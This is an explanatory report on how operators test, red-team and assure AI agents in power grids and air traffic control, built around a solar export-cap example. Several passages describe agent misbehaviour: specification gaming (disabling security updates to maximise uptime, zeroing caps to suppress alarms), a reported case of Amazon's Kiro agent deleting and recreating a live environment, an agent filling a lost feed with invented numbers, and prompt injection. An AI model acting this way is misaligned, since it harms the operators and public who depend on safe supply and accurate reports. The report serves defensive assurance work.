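# Testing, red-teaming and assurance of AI agents in public infrastructure

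## What is an AI agent in public infrastructure, and what does assuring it involve?

Public infrastructure means the systems that deliver essential services, such as electricity grids, water and sewage works, railways, roads and air traffic control. Computers have run much of this equipment for decades, mostly with fixed programs that engineers wrote for one task and checked against a written specification. Some operators have begun to add AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools, such as database queries, simulations or commands to equipment. A wrong action can injure people or cut off supply, so operators and regulators want assurance. Assurance is justified confidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use, based on evidence others can examine.

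### From the sensor to the office network

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment, so a fault in OT can open a valve or trip a power line.

Controllers operate the equipment directly. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that reads its sensors, applies its program and sets its outputs many times a second. A remote terminal unit (RTU) does a similar job at a distant site, such as an unstaffed substation, and reports back. Supervisory systems sit above the controllers. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software collects readings from many controllers and lets staff send commands to them, and a distributed control system (DCS) does much the same within one plant. The screens operators watch are called human-machine interfaces (HMIs).

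Engineers usually arrange all this in the layers of the Purdue model. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries used the model to sort AI applications in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The first three columns below follow their account, and the last applies it to an agent that manages solar power.

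| Level | What is there | Kinds of AI | In the solar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | A source of data for training predictive models | Voltage sensors, solar inverters |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, RTUs | Small pre-trained models in some newer controllers, for spotting anomalies, balancing load or holding a safe state | The controller that applies an export limit |
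| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, DCS, HMIs | Predictive models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators | The substation's SCADA display |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians (databases of past readings), production management | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators | Software that sets limits across many cables |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office IT | AI agents and large language models, often working on data exported from OT | Planning, billing, weather services |

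Most of the new agents run on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. CISA and its partners say that LLMs typically run at levels 4 and 5, and predictive models, which forecast a quantity or flag an odd reading, at levels 0 to 3. These levels give a fair picture of where the software runs but can mislead about risk, because an agent on an office server that can change a setting on a level 1 controller can affect what happens at level 1.

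### A utility's solar agent

One case makes the levels concrete, and every later question about testing and evidence applies to it. On a sunny afternoon the houses along a street may generate more solar power than they use, and the surplus flows back up the cable towards the substation. To push it that way, the voltage at the houses has to rise above the voltage at the substation. The rise is approximately

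ΔV ≈ (P·R + Q·X) / V

where P is the exported power, R the resistance of the cable, Q the reactive power (the part of the flow that shuttles back and forth without doing net work), X the cable's reactance and V the voltage.

In an invented example, a three-phase cable has 415 volts at the substation end, a resistance of 0.2 ohms, no reactive power, and an upper limit of 440 volts. Exporting 50 kilowatts raises the voltage by about 24 volts, to 439, just under the limit. Exporting 60 kilowatts raises it by about 29 volts, to 444. Voltage over the limit can damage appliances and cause inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, to shut off. The utility therefore caps how much power solar owners may export. It wants to adjust the cap as sun and demand change, because a fixed cap low enough for the worst afternoon wastes solar power on other afternoons.

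The utility's agent reads telemetry, the stream of measurements from the grid. It estimates how much export each cable can take over the next half hour, then requests or orders a new cap. It would probably work through software the control room already has. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026), a vendor's story on the website of the European electricity trade body, lists separate platforms for managing the distribution network, small generators and the wider energy system. Operators have to start and interpret studies in each one by hand, and the vendor offers an agent to run the tools and brief the operator.

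### Analysing, recommending, acting

Whether the solar agent recommends a cap or sets one matters more for assurance than which model it runs on. An agent that only analyses might report that the voltage on a street will probably cross 440 volts at one o'clock. An agent that recommends might propose cutting the cap from 60 to 50 kilowatts, and an operator would decide whether to send the change. An agent that acts would send the change itself, without waiting for an operator to decide.

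A utility can copy data out of the OT network to an agent that only analyses it, and leave no path back in. CISA and its partners encourage this arrangement. An agent that acts on equipment needs a return path, through which any fault in the agent, or any outsider who gains influence over it, can reach the equipment.

Some agents fall in between and can act only once somebody approves. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a research system of this kind, built on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical system, kept in line with that system's real state. The LLM may only pick tools from an approved list and fill in their settings. Separate software checks each proposal, and any action with side effects waits for an operator's explicit approval.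 A check outside the agent that must approve an action before it takes effect is called a safety gate. Guardrail is the wider term for any rule or filter that blocks or changes an agent's inputs, outputs or actions. When the researchers removed these controls, the same model carried out every restricted action without authorisation. The limits on the agent had come from the system around the model, so an assessor who examines only the model learns little about what the agent can do.

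The label on an installation is not quite enough to establish whether its agent recommends actions or takes them. If the operator stops reading proposals before approving them, a recommending agent becomes an acting one, even though the software has not changed.

### What operators run today

The clearest documented deployment is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid. CAISO receives a steady flow of requests to take power lines and generators out of service for maintenance. Staff must check each one, because a wrong or incomplete entry feeds into later reliability studies and can cause problems in real time. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by CAISO staff members Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a 2025 pilot in which an LLM-based assistant would flag anomalies in new requests, extract details such as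 the transmission paths affected, and recommend next steps. Operators would still make the final decision.

The system was in production by mid-2026, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's account of a conference panel. Khuhro is a senior vice-president of OATI, the company that supplies the system. CAISO also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, and in that role handles more than 500 new generator requests and 200 new transmission requests a day. One agent reviews the next day's outages overnight and writes a report. Another answers questions about operating procedures, with citations, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts. Khuhro also lists "autonomous agents", which start work without a prompt from a person. The functions he gives them are analysis, monitoring and advice, and reviewers keep final authority.

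In the headline result, the agents analyse more than 500 requests in under eight minutes a night, where review had taken analysts around 40 hours. This figure comes from a vendor and measures speed. Khuhro does not report how often the agents miss faulty requests, which an assessor would want to know first.

Air traffic control offers a larger but less clear-cut deployment. In June 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced a contract for SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories). According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), SMART analyses airline schedules, weather and airport capacity to predict congestion and coordinate routes and departure times before aircraft leave the ground. It entered service that September and draws on roughly 200 data streams, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*. By 11 November, less than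 five months after the contract, the FAA was extending it to the airspace of all 22 en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. Pope's *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (2026) reported that lawmakers had sought a pause in the Washington-area rollout, and Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026) noted that Congress had raised concerns about testing and oversight.

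The FAA's announcement does not call SMART an agent, and SMART may not choose its own tools as the California system does. The FAA's *SMART One Pager* describes forecasts and planning recommendations that support human decisions. Before the launch, the magazine Flying reported that human controllers would remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. SMART therefore belongs with the systems that make recommendations. A bad recommendation could still overload a sector of airspace, but a controller could still act to prevent a collision.

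Agents that act on equipment are much harder to find. The consultancy Verdantix judges in its *Market Insight* on grid operations that AI remains limited in real-time autonomous control because of security, regulatory and operational risks. Record-keeping also holds utilities back. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said that few utilities could trace afterwards what information an AI system had used, what actions it had taken and why. A solar agent that requests a new cap is close to what California already runs, but one that orders the cap goes a step further than either of these deployments.

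### Safety, security and the words for checking

Safety here means freedom from unacceptable physical harm to people, property or essential supply. Security means the protection of data and systems against deliberate interference. If a voltage sensor drifts out of calibration and the solar agent raises the cap too far, safety fails without an attacker. If an intruder copies customers' export records, security fails but nobody is hurt. If the intruder falsifies the voltage readings, the security failure causes a safety failure, so a team that tests for only one of the two will miss some failures.

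Verification and validation are easier to confuse. Verifying a system means checking it against its specification, while validating it means checking that it does what its users need under real conditions. Suppose the specification forbids the solar agent from requesting any cap that would take the calculated voltage above 440 volts. Engineers could run thousands of cases, find no violation and call the agent verified. But if the utility's records give the cable's resistance as 0.2 ohms when it is really 0.3, a cap of 50 kilowatts would allow about 451 volts at the houses. The agent would still meet its specification, so only validation against conditions on the real street would catch the error.

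Testing means running the system on chosen cases and comparing the results with what should have happened. If the cases resemble normal service, testers can estimate how often the agent fails in it. Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to make a system fail by acting as an adversary would. A red team looks for the worst failure it can cause and reports an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts or sessions that reach a defined harmful outcome. This rate alone does not predict how often the agent will fail in service, because that also depends on how often people attack it and how skilfully.

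US agencies group testing, evaluation, verification and validation under the acronym TEVV. Assurance goes further by using the results to draw a conclusion about use. Engineers often present it as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. A utility can have many test results and still have no assurance if the tests covered a different version of the agent or a different part of the grid.

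### Why an agent is harder to assure than a fixed program

A fixed program could manage the solar cap with a crude rule that cuts the cap by a tenth if the voltage stays above 438 volts for ten seconds. An engineer can list the rule's inputs, check each branch and expect the same readings to produce the same result next year.

An agent built on an LLM does not meet the last of those expectations. CISA and its partners point out that developers usually build randomness into an LLM's output, so the same input can lead to different responses. A single pass on a test case shows only that the agent can get the case right, so the tester has to run it many times to learn how often it does. Reducing the randomness makes responses to identical inputs more consistent, but live telemetry rarely repeats exactly, and a small change in the input may still change the agent's decision.

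An agent's inputs are also open-ended. The fixed rule takes one number, whereas an agent may read maintenance notes, operators' messages and weather bulletins, and nobody can list everything those might contain. Some inputs are ambiguous. In Khuhro's example, a grid operator who asks which outages affect "COI" means the California-Oregon Intertie, but a general chatbot may take it to mean a certificate of insurance. Inputs can also carry attacks. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they were legitimate. A voltage threshold has no comparable weakness, although an attacker can still falsify the reading.

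Assurance also has to account for the length of the task. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) describe the typical agent as a loop in which it observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, updates its memory and starts again. They warn that errors can accumulate from one round to the next and that some actions are irreversible. If each step is right with probability p, and the steps are independent, the probability of completing n steps without error is pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 61 per cent of the time. Real agents can do better than this, because they sometimes notice a mistake and repair it, or worse, because they may misread a unit early on and base everything afterwards on the misreading. Testing the steps one at a time does not show which will happen, so testers have to test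 whole tasks.

Finally, the system may change after it is tested. CISA and its partners report that equipment vendors increasingly build AI into their products, and that some of this AI needs an internet connection to work. If the solar agent calls a model that its vendor hosts, the vendor can replace that model without any change at the utility, and the earlier test results then no longer describe the system in use. Results can also become outdated without an update. As more homes get solar panels, conditions on the grid grow less like the model's training data, and the model's accuracy may decline, a problem known as drift.

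Continuously retraining the model on live data might reduce drift, but the operator would then have to assure an agent that keeps changing. The panel that Khuhro describes opposed this for control rooms because governance, reproducibility and validation matter too much there. Ruling out continuous retraining covers only the updates a utility makes itself. For the vendor's updates, the utility needs a contract that requires notice of each change, and it needs enough test capacity to repeat the relevant checks before the new version reaches the grid.

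## How can such an agent cause harm?

The solar agent can affect the physical world only through the export cap, which it could set too high or too low. Other agents in a utility may control more than one setting, but an assessor can study any agent by working out which of its actions would be dangerous and what could lead it to take them.

### Five kinds of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, sorts the risks of agents into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Its examples come from office computing, but the same weaknesses can cause physical damage at a utility.

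Privilege is the access an agent holds. In the guidance's example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad rights over its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's rights and approves payments. The audit log records these actions as the trusted agent's. A water utility could make the same mistake by giving an agent that only needs to book repairs a copy of a senior technician's account, which can also change the chlorine dose.

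Design and configuration risks come from choices that engineers make before the agent starts work. The guidance warns about permissions that a system checks only once, at start-up. Suppose a railway agent may restore power to a line after maintenance, and its software checks that the track is clear only at the start of the shift. If a crew goes out an hour later, the agent still has its permission and can restore power while the crew is working on the line, unless a person or a separate protective device intervenes.

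Behaviour covers what the agent does with its access. The guidance describes an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that turns off security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent meets the stated goal but defeats its purpose. A solar agent told to minimise voltage alarms could set every cap to zero. CISA and its partners list bypassing safety processes as a risk of AI in OT, and a badly chosen target can also lead an agent to do this. The guidance also counts deception, misread instructions and prompt injection as behaviour, so the category includes both an agent's own errors and the work of attackers.

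Structural risks arise from the connections among agents, tools and outside services. Suppose a forecasting agent loses its weather feed and fills the gap with plausible numbers. The solar agent treats them as a real forecast and raises the caps, and a third agent plans to charge batteries with power that never arrives. Al-Refai and colleagues warn that minor errors spread from agent to agent in this way. They want assessors to examine the links between agents as well as the reliability of each one.

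Poor accountability can stop the utility from finding out what overloaded a cable. If the forecasting agent, the solar agent and the safety gate come from three vendors and keep separate logs, engineers may not be able to tell which one produced a bad number. The utility then has to shut down all three or keep running with a fault it cannot locate.

### What sets off a failure

These categories describe weaknesses. A tester also needs to know what could turn a weakness into an accident, because different triggers call for different tests. Suppose the voltage at the houses on the solar street goes over the 440-volt limit.

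An attacker could have caused the error by hiding instructions in a maintenance note, falsifying a voltage reading or taking over the agent's account. Bad records could also have caused it, for example by understating the cable's resistance, and better defences against intruders would not catch a mistake in the records.

The agent can also go wrong by itself, with correct data and no attacker, for example by confusing one street with the next. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in a calendar agent. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, as it should, but reveals the nature of the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. Each tool works correctly, and the harm comes from how the agent combines them.

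Two controllers can each work as intended and still be unsafe together. Some substations have a tap changer, which raises or lowers the voltage on all the cables a transformer feeds. If heavy demand lowers the voltage on a neighbouring cable, the tap changer may raise the voltage at the substation end from 415 to 425 volts. On the solar street, a 50-kilowatt export then produces about 449 volts instead of 439.

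Operators may also contribute to harm. An operator may approve a bad cap because the agent's proposals have been good for months, while the agent's designers were relying on the operator to catch the bad ones.

### Incidents in operating services

The best-known disruption that reporters have linked to an agent was the outage of a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, connected the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. According to The Decoder's account of that report, engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that customers used, and Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also told the Financial Times about a second incident involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer.

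Amazon rejected the story in February 2026. It blamed "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access permissions, and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. By its account, the disruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. Amazon called the report of a second event "entirely false". It said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

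The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro made the change. If the Financial Times's sources are right, Kiro chose to make the deletion and its permissions allowed it to. An assessor would want to deal with both the privilege failure that Amazon describes and the behaviour failure that the newspaper describes. Whether the second incident happened is still disputed.

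Another Amazon case involved a tool that only gave advice. Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early 2026. Amazon said that in one of them, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* dates this statement to 11 March. Amazon maintained that the cause was unrelated to AI, because its own systems had let a user's error spread too far. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Even by Amazon's account, an engineer trusted bad advice based on an outdated record, and this contributed to an outage. A utility's cable records can go out of date in the same way.

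Neither case involved physical equipment. Outside evaluations of AI models, there are almost no public reports of operators' own agents disrupting physical infrastructure. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera, which sells AI security products, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, but it presents them as failures of enterprise systems.

Reports on energy and water tend to be about attackers. OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026) relays a US government warning that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers. *AI in the Breach*, by the security company Dragos, describes an intruder who used AI to target a water utility's operational technology. Dragos also says some public discussion has amplified fear and hype about AI agents disrupting infrastructure.

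The small number of known incidents is not reassuring, because few agents operate equipment yet. Staff might also not recognise an agent's part in an incident, since few utilities could reconstruct afterwards what an AI system had done. Utilities therefore cannot rely on accident statistics to decide what to test. They have to start from the harm they want to prevent and reason back to its causes.

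### From losses to unsafe actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for doing this. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) contrasts it with older techniques that trace accidents through a chain of failures. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, so it can identify accidents that happen even when every component works, like the one with the tap changer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend STPA for agents because agents' security risks often emerge from interactions between components. STPA is well established in aviation, but according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), its use on the most advanced AI systems began only recently.

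The analysis starts with losses, meaning harm to anything the people involved value. For the solar agent, these could be injury or property damage, interrupted supply, and wasted solar power.

The next step is to identify the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard on the solar street is a voltage above 440 volts at the houses. A failed voltage sensor is a possible cause of that hazard, but is not itself a hazard. The street has at least two more hazards, since the voltage may swing repeatedly up and down, or the cap may stay far below what the cable can carry. *Towards a Systematic Approach for Smart Grid Hazard Analysis and Experiment Specification* (Smith, Piatkowska and colleagues, 2023) examines a similar low-voltage network with solar panels, and its hazards also include excessive voltage and voltage swings.

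The analyst then draws the control structure, a map of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. The operator supervises the solar agent, the agent sends caps to local controllers, and those controllers limit the inverters. Voltage readings travel back up. The map should also include the tap changer, because it acts on the same voltage from the other end of the cable. If the map shows that the agent doesn't receive the tap changer's settings, the analyst has found a gap before testing begins.

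An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types, and all of them can push the solar street over its limit:

| The action is | Example | Voltage at the houses when exports reach the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The agent sets a cap of 60 kW while the substation is at 415 V | About 444 V |
| Missing | The tap changer raises the substation to 425 V, and the agent leaves the cap at 50 kW | About 449 V |
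| Mistimed | The tap changer is about to lower the substation from 415 to 410 V, which would make 60 kW safe, but the agent raises the cap first | About 444 V until the tap changer moves |
| Held too long | The agent sets 60 kW for half an hour while the substation is at 410 V, and the cap stays in force after the substation returns to 415 V | About 439 V, then 444 V |

Leveson and Thomas require the analyst to state the context of each unsafe action, because the same action can be safe in one context and unsafe in another. A cap of 60 kilowatts, for example, is safe at 410 volts and unsafe at 415. The context must be the true state of the system, even if the controller has it wrong. They also want the analyst to list unsafe actions even where a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might fail. They say the four types of unsafe action are provably complete, but an analyst can still overlook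 a context, and one who didn't know about the tap changer would miss half of this table.

Loss scenarios explain how an unsafe action could happen. Often the controller's model of the system is wrong because feedback is incorrect, late or missing, or because the controller misinterprets correct feedback. Its decision procedure may also be flawed, or another controller may have given it a bad instruction. A safe command can also fail to reach the equipment. For example, the agent might send a command to lower the inverters' cap to 50 kilowatts, lose the connection and continue as if the cap had changed, while the inverters still follow the old one.

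A trained model has no readable code that an engineer could check for a flawed decision procedure. *RL-STPA* (2026) therefore has to reinterpret the steps of STPA for controllers that learn by trial and error. An analyst can note that an LLM agent might choose badly, but has to test the agent to find out when it does.

Smith and colleagues design a test around a scenario in which inverters receive a new setting too late because voltage measurements arrive late, perhaps over a poor or jammed wireless link. The test starts with the grid in its normal state. Testers delay the readings that chosen buildings receive, for example by a tenth of a second or a second, and change the load so that the controllers have to respond. They measure the voltage along the whole line, then vary the delay and the number and location of the buildings. The researchers call for experiments because the severity is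 hard to work out on paper. For an agent that plans half an hour ahead, testers would need to try delays of minutes.

### Three requirements for the solar agent

An unsafe action can be rewritten as a rule that forbids it, such as "the agent must not set 60 kilowatts while the substation is at 415 volts". But a testable requirement should cover more than one case and specify what to measure.

Doshi and colleagues began with a requirement that their calendar agent notify people promptly when an event changes. A model may interpret that requirement in different ways, and nobody can verify it as written. They replaced it with a rule that one email to every attendee must directly follow each change. They want software outside the agent to enforce such rules. In a formal model of their design without the rules, an automated search quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data. With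 the rules in place, it found none, though it only explored sequences up to a limited length.

The solar table leads to three requirements, with invented figures. First, no cap may take effect if it would put the calculated voltage at any house above 440 volts. The calculation must use a substation voltage measured within the past minute and the highest plausible cable resistance. This guards against wrong caps and caps the agent raises too early, because a planned tap change does not count until it shows up in the measurements. Testers can give the agent misleading notes, incorrect records and ambiguous orders in a simulation, and count how many unsafe caps take effect, with a target of zero. Uncertainty about cable resistance lowers the highest permissible cap. If the resistance might be 0.3 ohms instead of 0.2, the cap falls from just under 52 kilowatts to just under 35, so the utility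 has a good reason to measure its cables.

To guard against the agent failing to act, the utility could require that a lower cap reach the inverters within 60 seconds whenever the voltage measured at a house exceeds 440 volts, whether or not the agent responds. Testers would raise the simulated substation voltage to 425 volts and time the response with the agent working normally, running slowly and switched off. They should measure the response time at the inverters, because the agent's log records only when it sent the order.

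Finally, every cap should expire after 30 minutes. If no replacement based on readings less than five minutes old has arrived by then, the local controllers should fall back to 20 kilowatts. That keeps the houses below 440 volts even if the resistance is 0.3 ohms and the substation is at 425 volts. Testers can cut off the readings, or delay them by increasing amounts, and check that the fallback starts on time. They should also record how often it starts in ordinary conditions, because a fallback that runs every afternoon wastes the solar power the agent was supposed to save.

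All three requirements depend on accurate voltage readings. If an intruder makes the sensors read 415 volts when the substation is actually at 425, the system could pass every check while the houses receive too much voltage. The analyst therefore has to go through the loss scenarios again with the sensors as the target, and may add a requirement for a second, independent measurement.

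## How is an agent tested before it reaches live equipment?

The utility now has three requirements for its solar agent and needs to try to make the agent violate them where no one's house is at risk. It can test in five environments, each with more real equipment than the last. Mistakes have more serious consequences as real equipment is added, so the early environments should catch as many as possible.

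| Environment | What is real | Result of an unsafe cap |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | The agent | A number in a log goes above 440 |
| Digital twin | The agent, and data about the actual street | The model of the street goes over its limit |
| Hardware in the loop | The agent, a local controller and perhaps an inverter | A real controller applies the cap to a simulated cable |
| Shadow running | Everything, but the agent cannot send orders | An engineer reads about it afterwards |
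| Limited live use | Everything, on a few streets | Houses may receive too much voltage unless another safeguard works |

### Simple simulation

A simple simulation of the solar street needs little more than the voltage equation, a list of houses and a clock. Testers can run the agent through thousands of simulated afternoons and repeat each one to see how often it handles that afternoon correctly. This exposes reasoning errors, such as confusing two streets or forgetting that a cap is about to expire.

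The results depend heavily on which afternoons the testers choose. Days drawn at random from last year's records show how the agent would do in ordinary service, but most of them are easy. If the voltage comes near its limit on 20 days a year, a random sample of 100 days will contain only about five or six of them. Testers therefore have to add difficult cases on purpose, and the unsafe actions and loss scenarios from STPA are a good source. These cases might include rare events, such as a sunny public holiday when the local factory is shut and demand is very low. They might also include faulty data. A degraded sensor may freeze, drift or report late, and records may give the wrong cable resistance or not show that a crew has moved the street to another transformer.

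Testers should report results for each group of cases separately. An agent that passes 980 of 1,000 ordinary cases and 10 of 20 cases with faulty sensors has an overall pass rate of 97 per cent, which hides its 50 per cent failure rate on the faulty-sensor cases.

A few test cases should have no good answer. For example, if the substation is at 442 volts, no export cap will bring the voltage at the houses below 440, so the agent should alert an operator instead of trying one cap after another.

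### Scoring by the true state

Testers might make a voltage sensor read six volts low, so that the agent sees 436 volts when the simulated street is at 442, which is over the limit. If the agent leaves the cap alone and reports that the street is within limits, it has failed the test, but anyone scoring the run from its readings or report would record a pass. Testers therefore need to score the run by the true voltage and keep that value where the agent cannot read it, since otherwise the agent could look up the answer instead of working it out.

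Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, built a public benchmark this way. The team also developed the Greek digital twin. Their agent does the work of a grid planner who wants to know which two lines would cause the worst overloads if both failed at once. The test grid has 46 lines and transformers, which gives 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 possible pairs. The agent has rough ranking tools to help it choose, but it may run the exact calculation on only 80 pairs. It then submits the 20 it considers worst. A hidden evaluator has calculated all 1,035 and scores the agent on

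(true worst 20 pairs that the agent both checked and submitted) / 20

An agent gets no credit for a correct guess it did not check. The researchers ran each method on eight versions of the grid, with different levels of demand and generation.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Check the pairs whose lines carry the heaviest loads (no AI) | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Choose 80 pairs at random | 8% |
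| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

GPT-5.5 easily beat random choice, but a simple rule that any engineer could write did much better. Without the first row for comparison, GPT-5.5's score might look respectable. Its results also varied far more across the eight versions, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, against about 2 for the rule. Command-R checked 13 per cent of the worst pairs but usually failed to submit a report, so an operator would have learned nothing from it. None of the language models used the available tool for shifting generation to relieve the overloads.

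OpenAI has released stronger models since, and Mylonas and colleagues do not present the scores as a final ranking. Their simplified calculation also leaves out voltage, which the solar agent has to manage. But the comparison with a simple rule is worth copying in any test. For the solar agent, the obvious rule to compare against is the fixed program that cuts the cap by a tenth when the voltage stays high.

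The benchmark also defines a false-safe rate, the share of dangerous cases missing from the agent's checked and submitted list. In this trial even a perfect agent would have a rate of at least 62 per cent, because 52 pairs count as dangerous and the agent can report only 20. A utility that borrows the measure should let its agent report every danger it finds.

*PowerBench* (2026) is a separate benchmark that tests how agents retrieve and analyse power-system data. The leading models did reasonably well on tasks about one device but struggled when they had to combine data from several. In many of the failures, the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed. The solar agent might likewise read the inverters' data and the tap changer's setting and still not work out what the devices do together.

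A simple simulation can only test the agent against things its designers included, so if they left out the tap changer, the simulation won't reveal failures involving it. Before moving on, the utility should see no unsafe caps take effect in any group of cases over repeated runs, and the agent should save more solar power than the fixed program does. Engineers should also be able to explain each failure they found and fixed.

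### The Mjölnir and Stormbreaker testbeds

A small utility may not have the staff to build such tests. The US Department of Energy's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) developed two shared testbeds with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. CESER (2026) announced one of them, the Mjölnir AI Testbed, on 14 April. Users upload a model that supports energy operations, planning or grid management and run adversarial tests on it. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker compromises it. Users can also compare models under the same attacks. CESER intends the testbed for utilities, grid operators, vendors, national laboratories, research institutions and other qualified organisations.

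Testing an uploaded model works better for a forecasting model than for an agent, whose behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and surroundings. On 16 July CESER (2026) announced Stormbreaker, which extends Mjölnir to large language models and agents in power systems and OT. It offers two methods. In configuration transfer, testers change one or more components, such as the instructions or tools, and measure the effect in a controlled experiment. A utility could use this to learn whether rewritten instructions make the solar agent more cautious or just slower. In limit discovery, testers make a scenario harder until the model fails. They could lengthen the delay in the solar agent's voltage readings until it sets an unsafe cap, because knowing that limit is more useful to an engineer than knowing that the agent passed at a single delay.

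CESER invites utilities, grid operators, technology providers and laboratories to get in touch about using Stormbreaker or seeing a demonstration. Neither announcement reports results for any model or agent.

### Digital twins and the trainee controllers' exam

A digital twin replaces the generic street with a model of the real one, including its cables, its tap changer and its usual demand, so it can reveal problems that arise only there. But the twin can also contain the same errors as the agent. If both take the cable's resistance from the same wrong record, the agent could pass every test and still overload the street.

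The utility therefore has to check the twin's accuracy before using it to test the agent. Engineers can replay last summer's sunshine, demand and caps, then compare the voltages the twin calculates with those the meters recorded. If the twin is often wrong by two volts, a calculated 439 volts does not show that a cap is safe, and testers should fail anything above 438.

Project Bluebird has taken this approach much further than most. It is a partnership between NATS, the UK's leading provider of air traffic services, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the project's digital twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. The project also rebuilt part of the NATS course for trainee controllers inside the twin, so that software could take the same practical exam as people.

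Trainees spend five months on this first course and control about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector of airspace, then take exam exercises they have not seen before. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, let agents use the practice exercises freely but held back the exams. Each agent then controlled three half-hour exam exercises while an instructor watched, graded it and wrote a report. A certified assessor read the reports and judged each area of competence satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass. The researchers left out radio communication and human factors, such as a trainee's attitude and resilience.

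Two prototypes, Hawk and Falcon, took the exam, and neither uses a language model. Hawk follows rules its developers drew from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses optimisation to find efficient flight paths.

| Agent and exam date | Judged satisfactory | Judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four areas |
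| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Both agents failed on safety even though, in the runs the assessors commented on, they kept all aircraft at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart. Trainees learn to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller never gave another one, whatever the wind does and however slowly a pilot responds. The assessor's comments on Hawk record six failures to ensure separation in this sense and one unsafe clearance. A program that counted only actual losses of separation would have missed all seven. The solar agent could have the same fault. Testers should count a cap as bad if the voltage stayed below 440 volts only because a cloud happened to pass.

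Hawk improved between January and August, but possibly by less than its results suggest. Its developers revised it using the assessor's written comments on its first exam. Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises, so the August test probably reused them, and some of the improvement may not carry over to new traffic. A utility that tests its agent in several rounds should reserve new test cases for each round.

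To check whether human judges agree, the researchers had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.64. That is far above chance, and the instructors were about as consistent on agents as on people. However, they still disagreed enough that one instructor's grade for one run should not decide whether an agent moves on.

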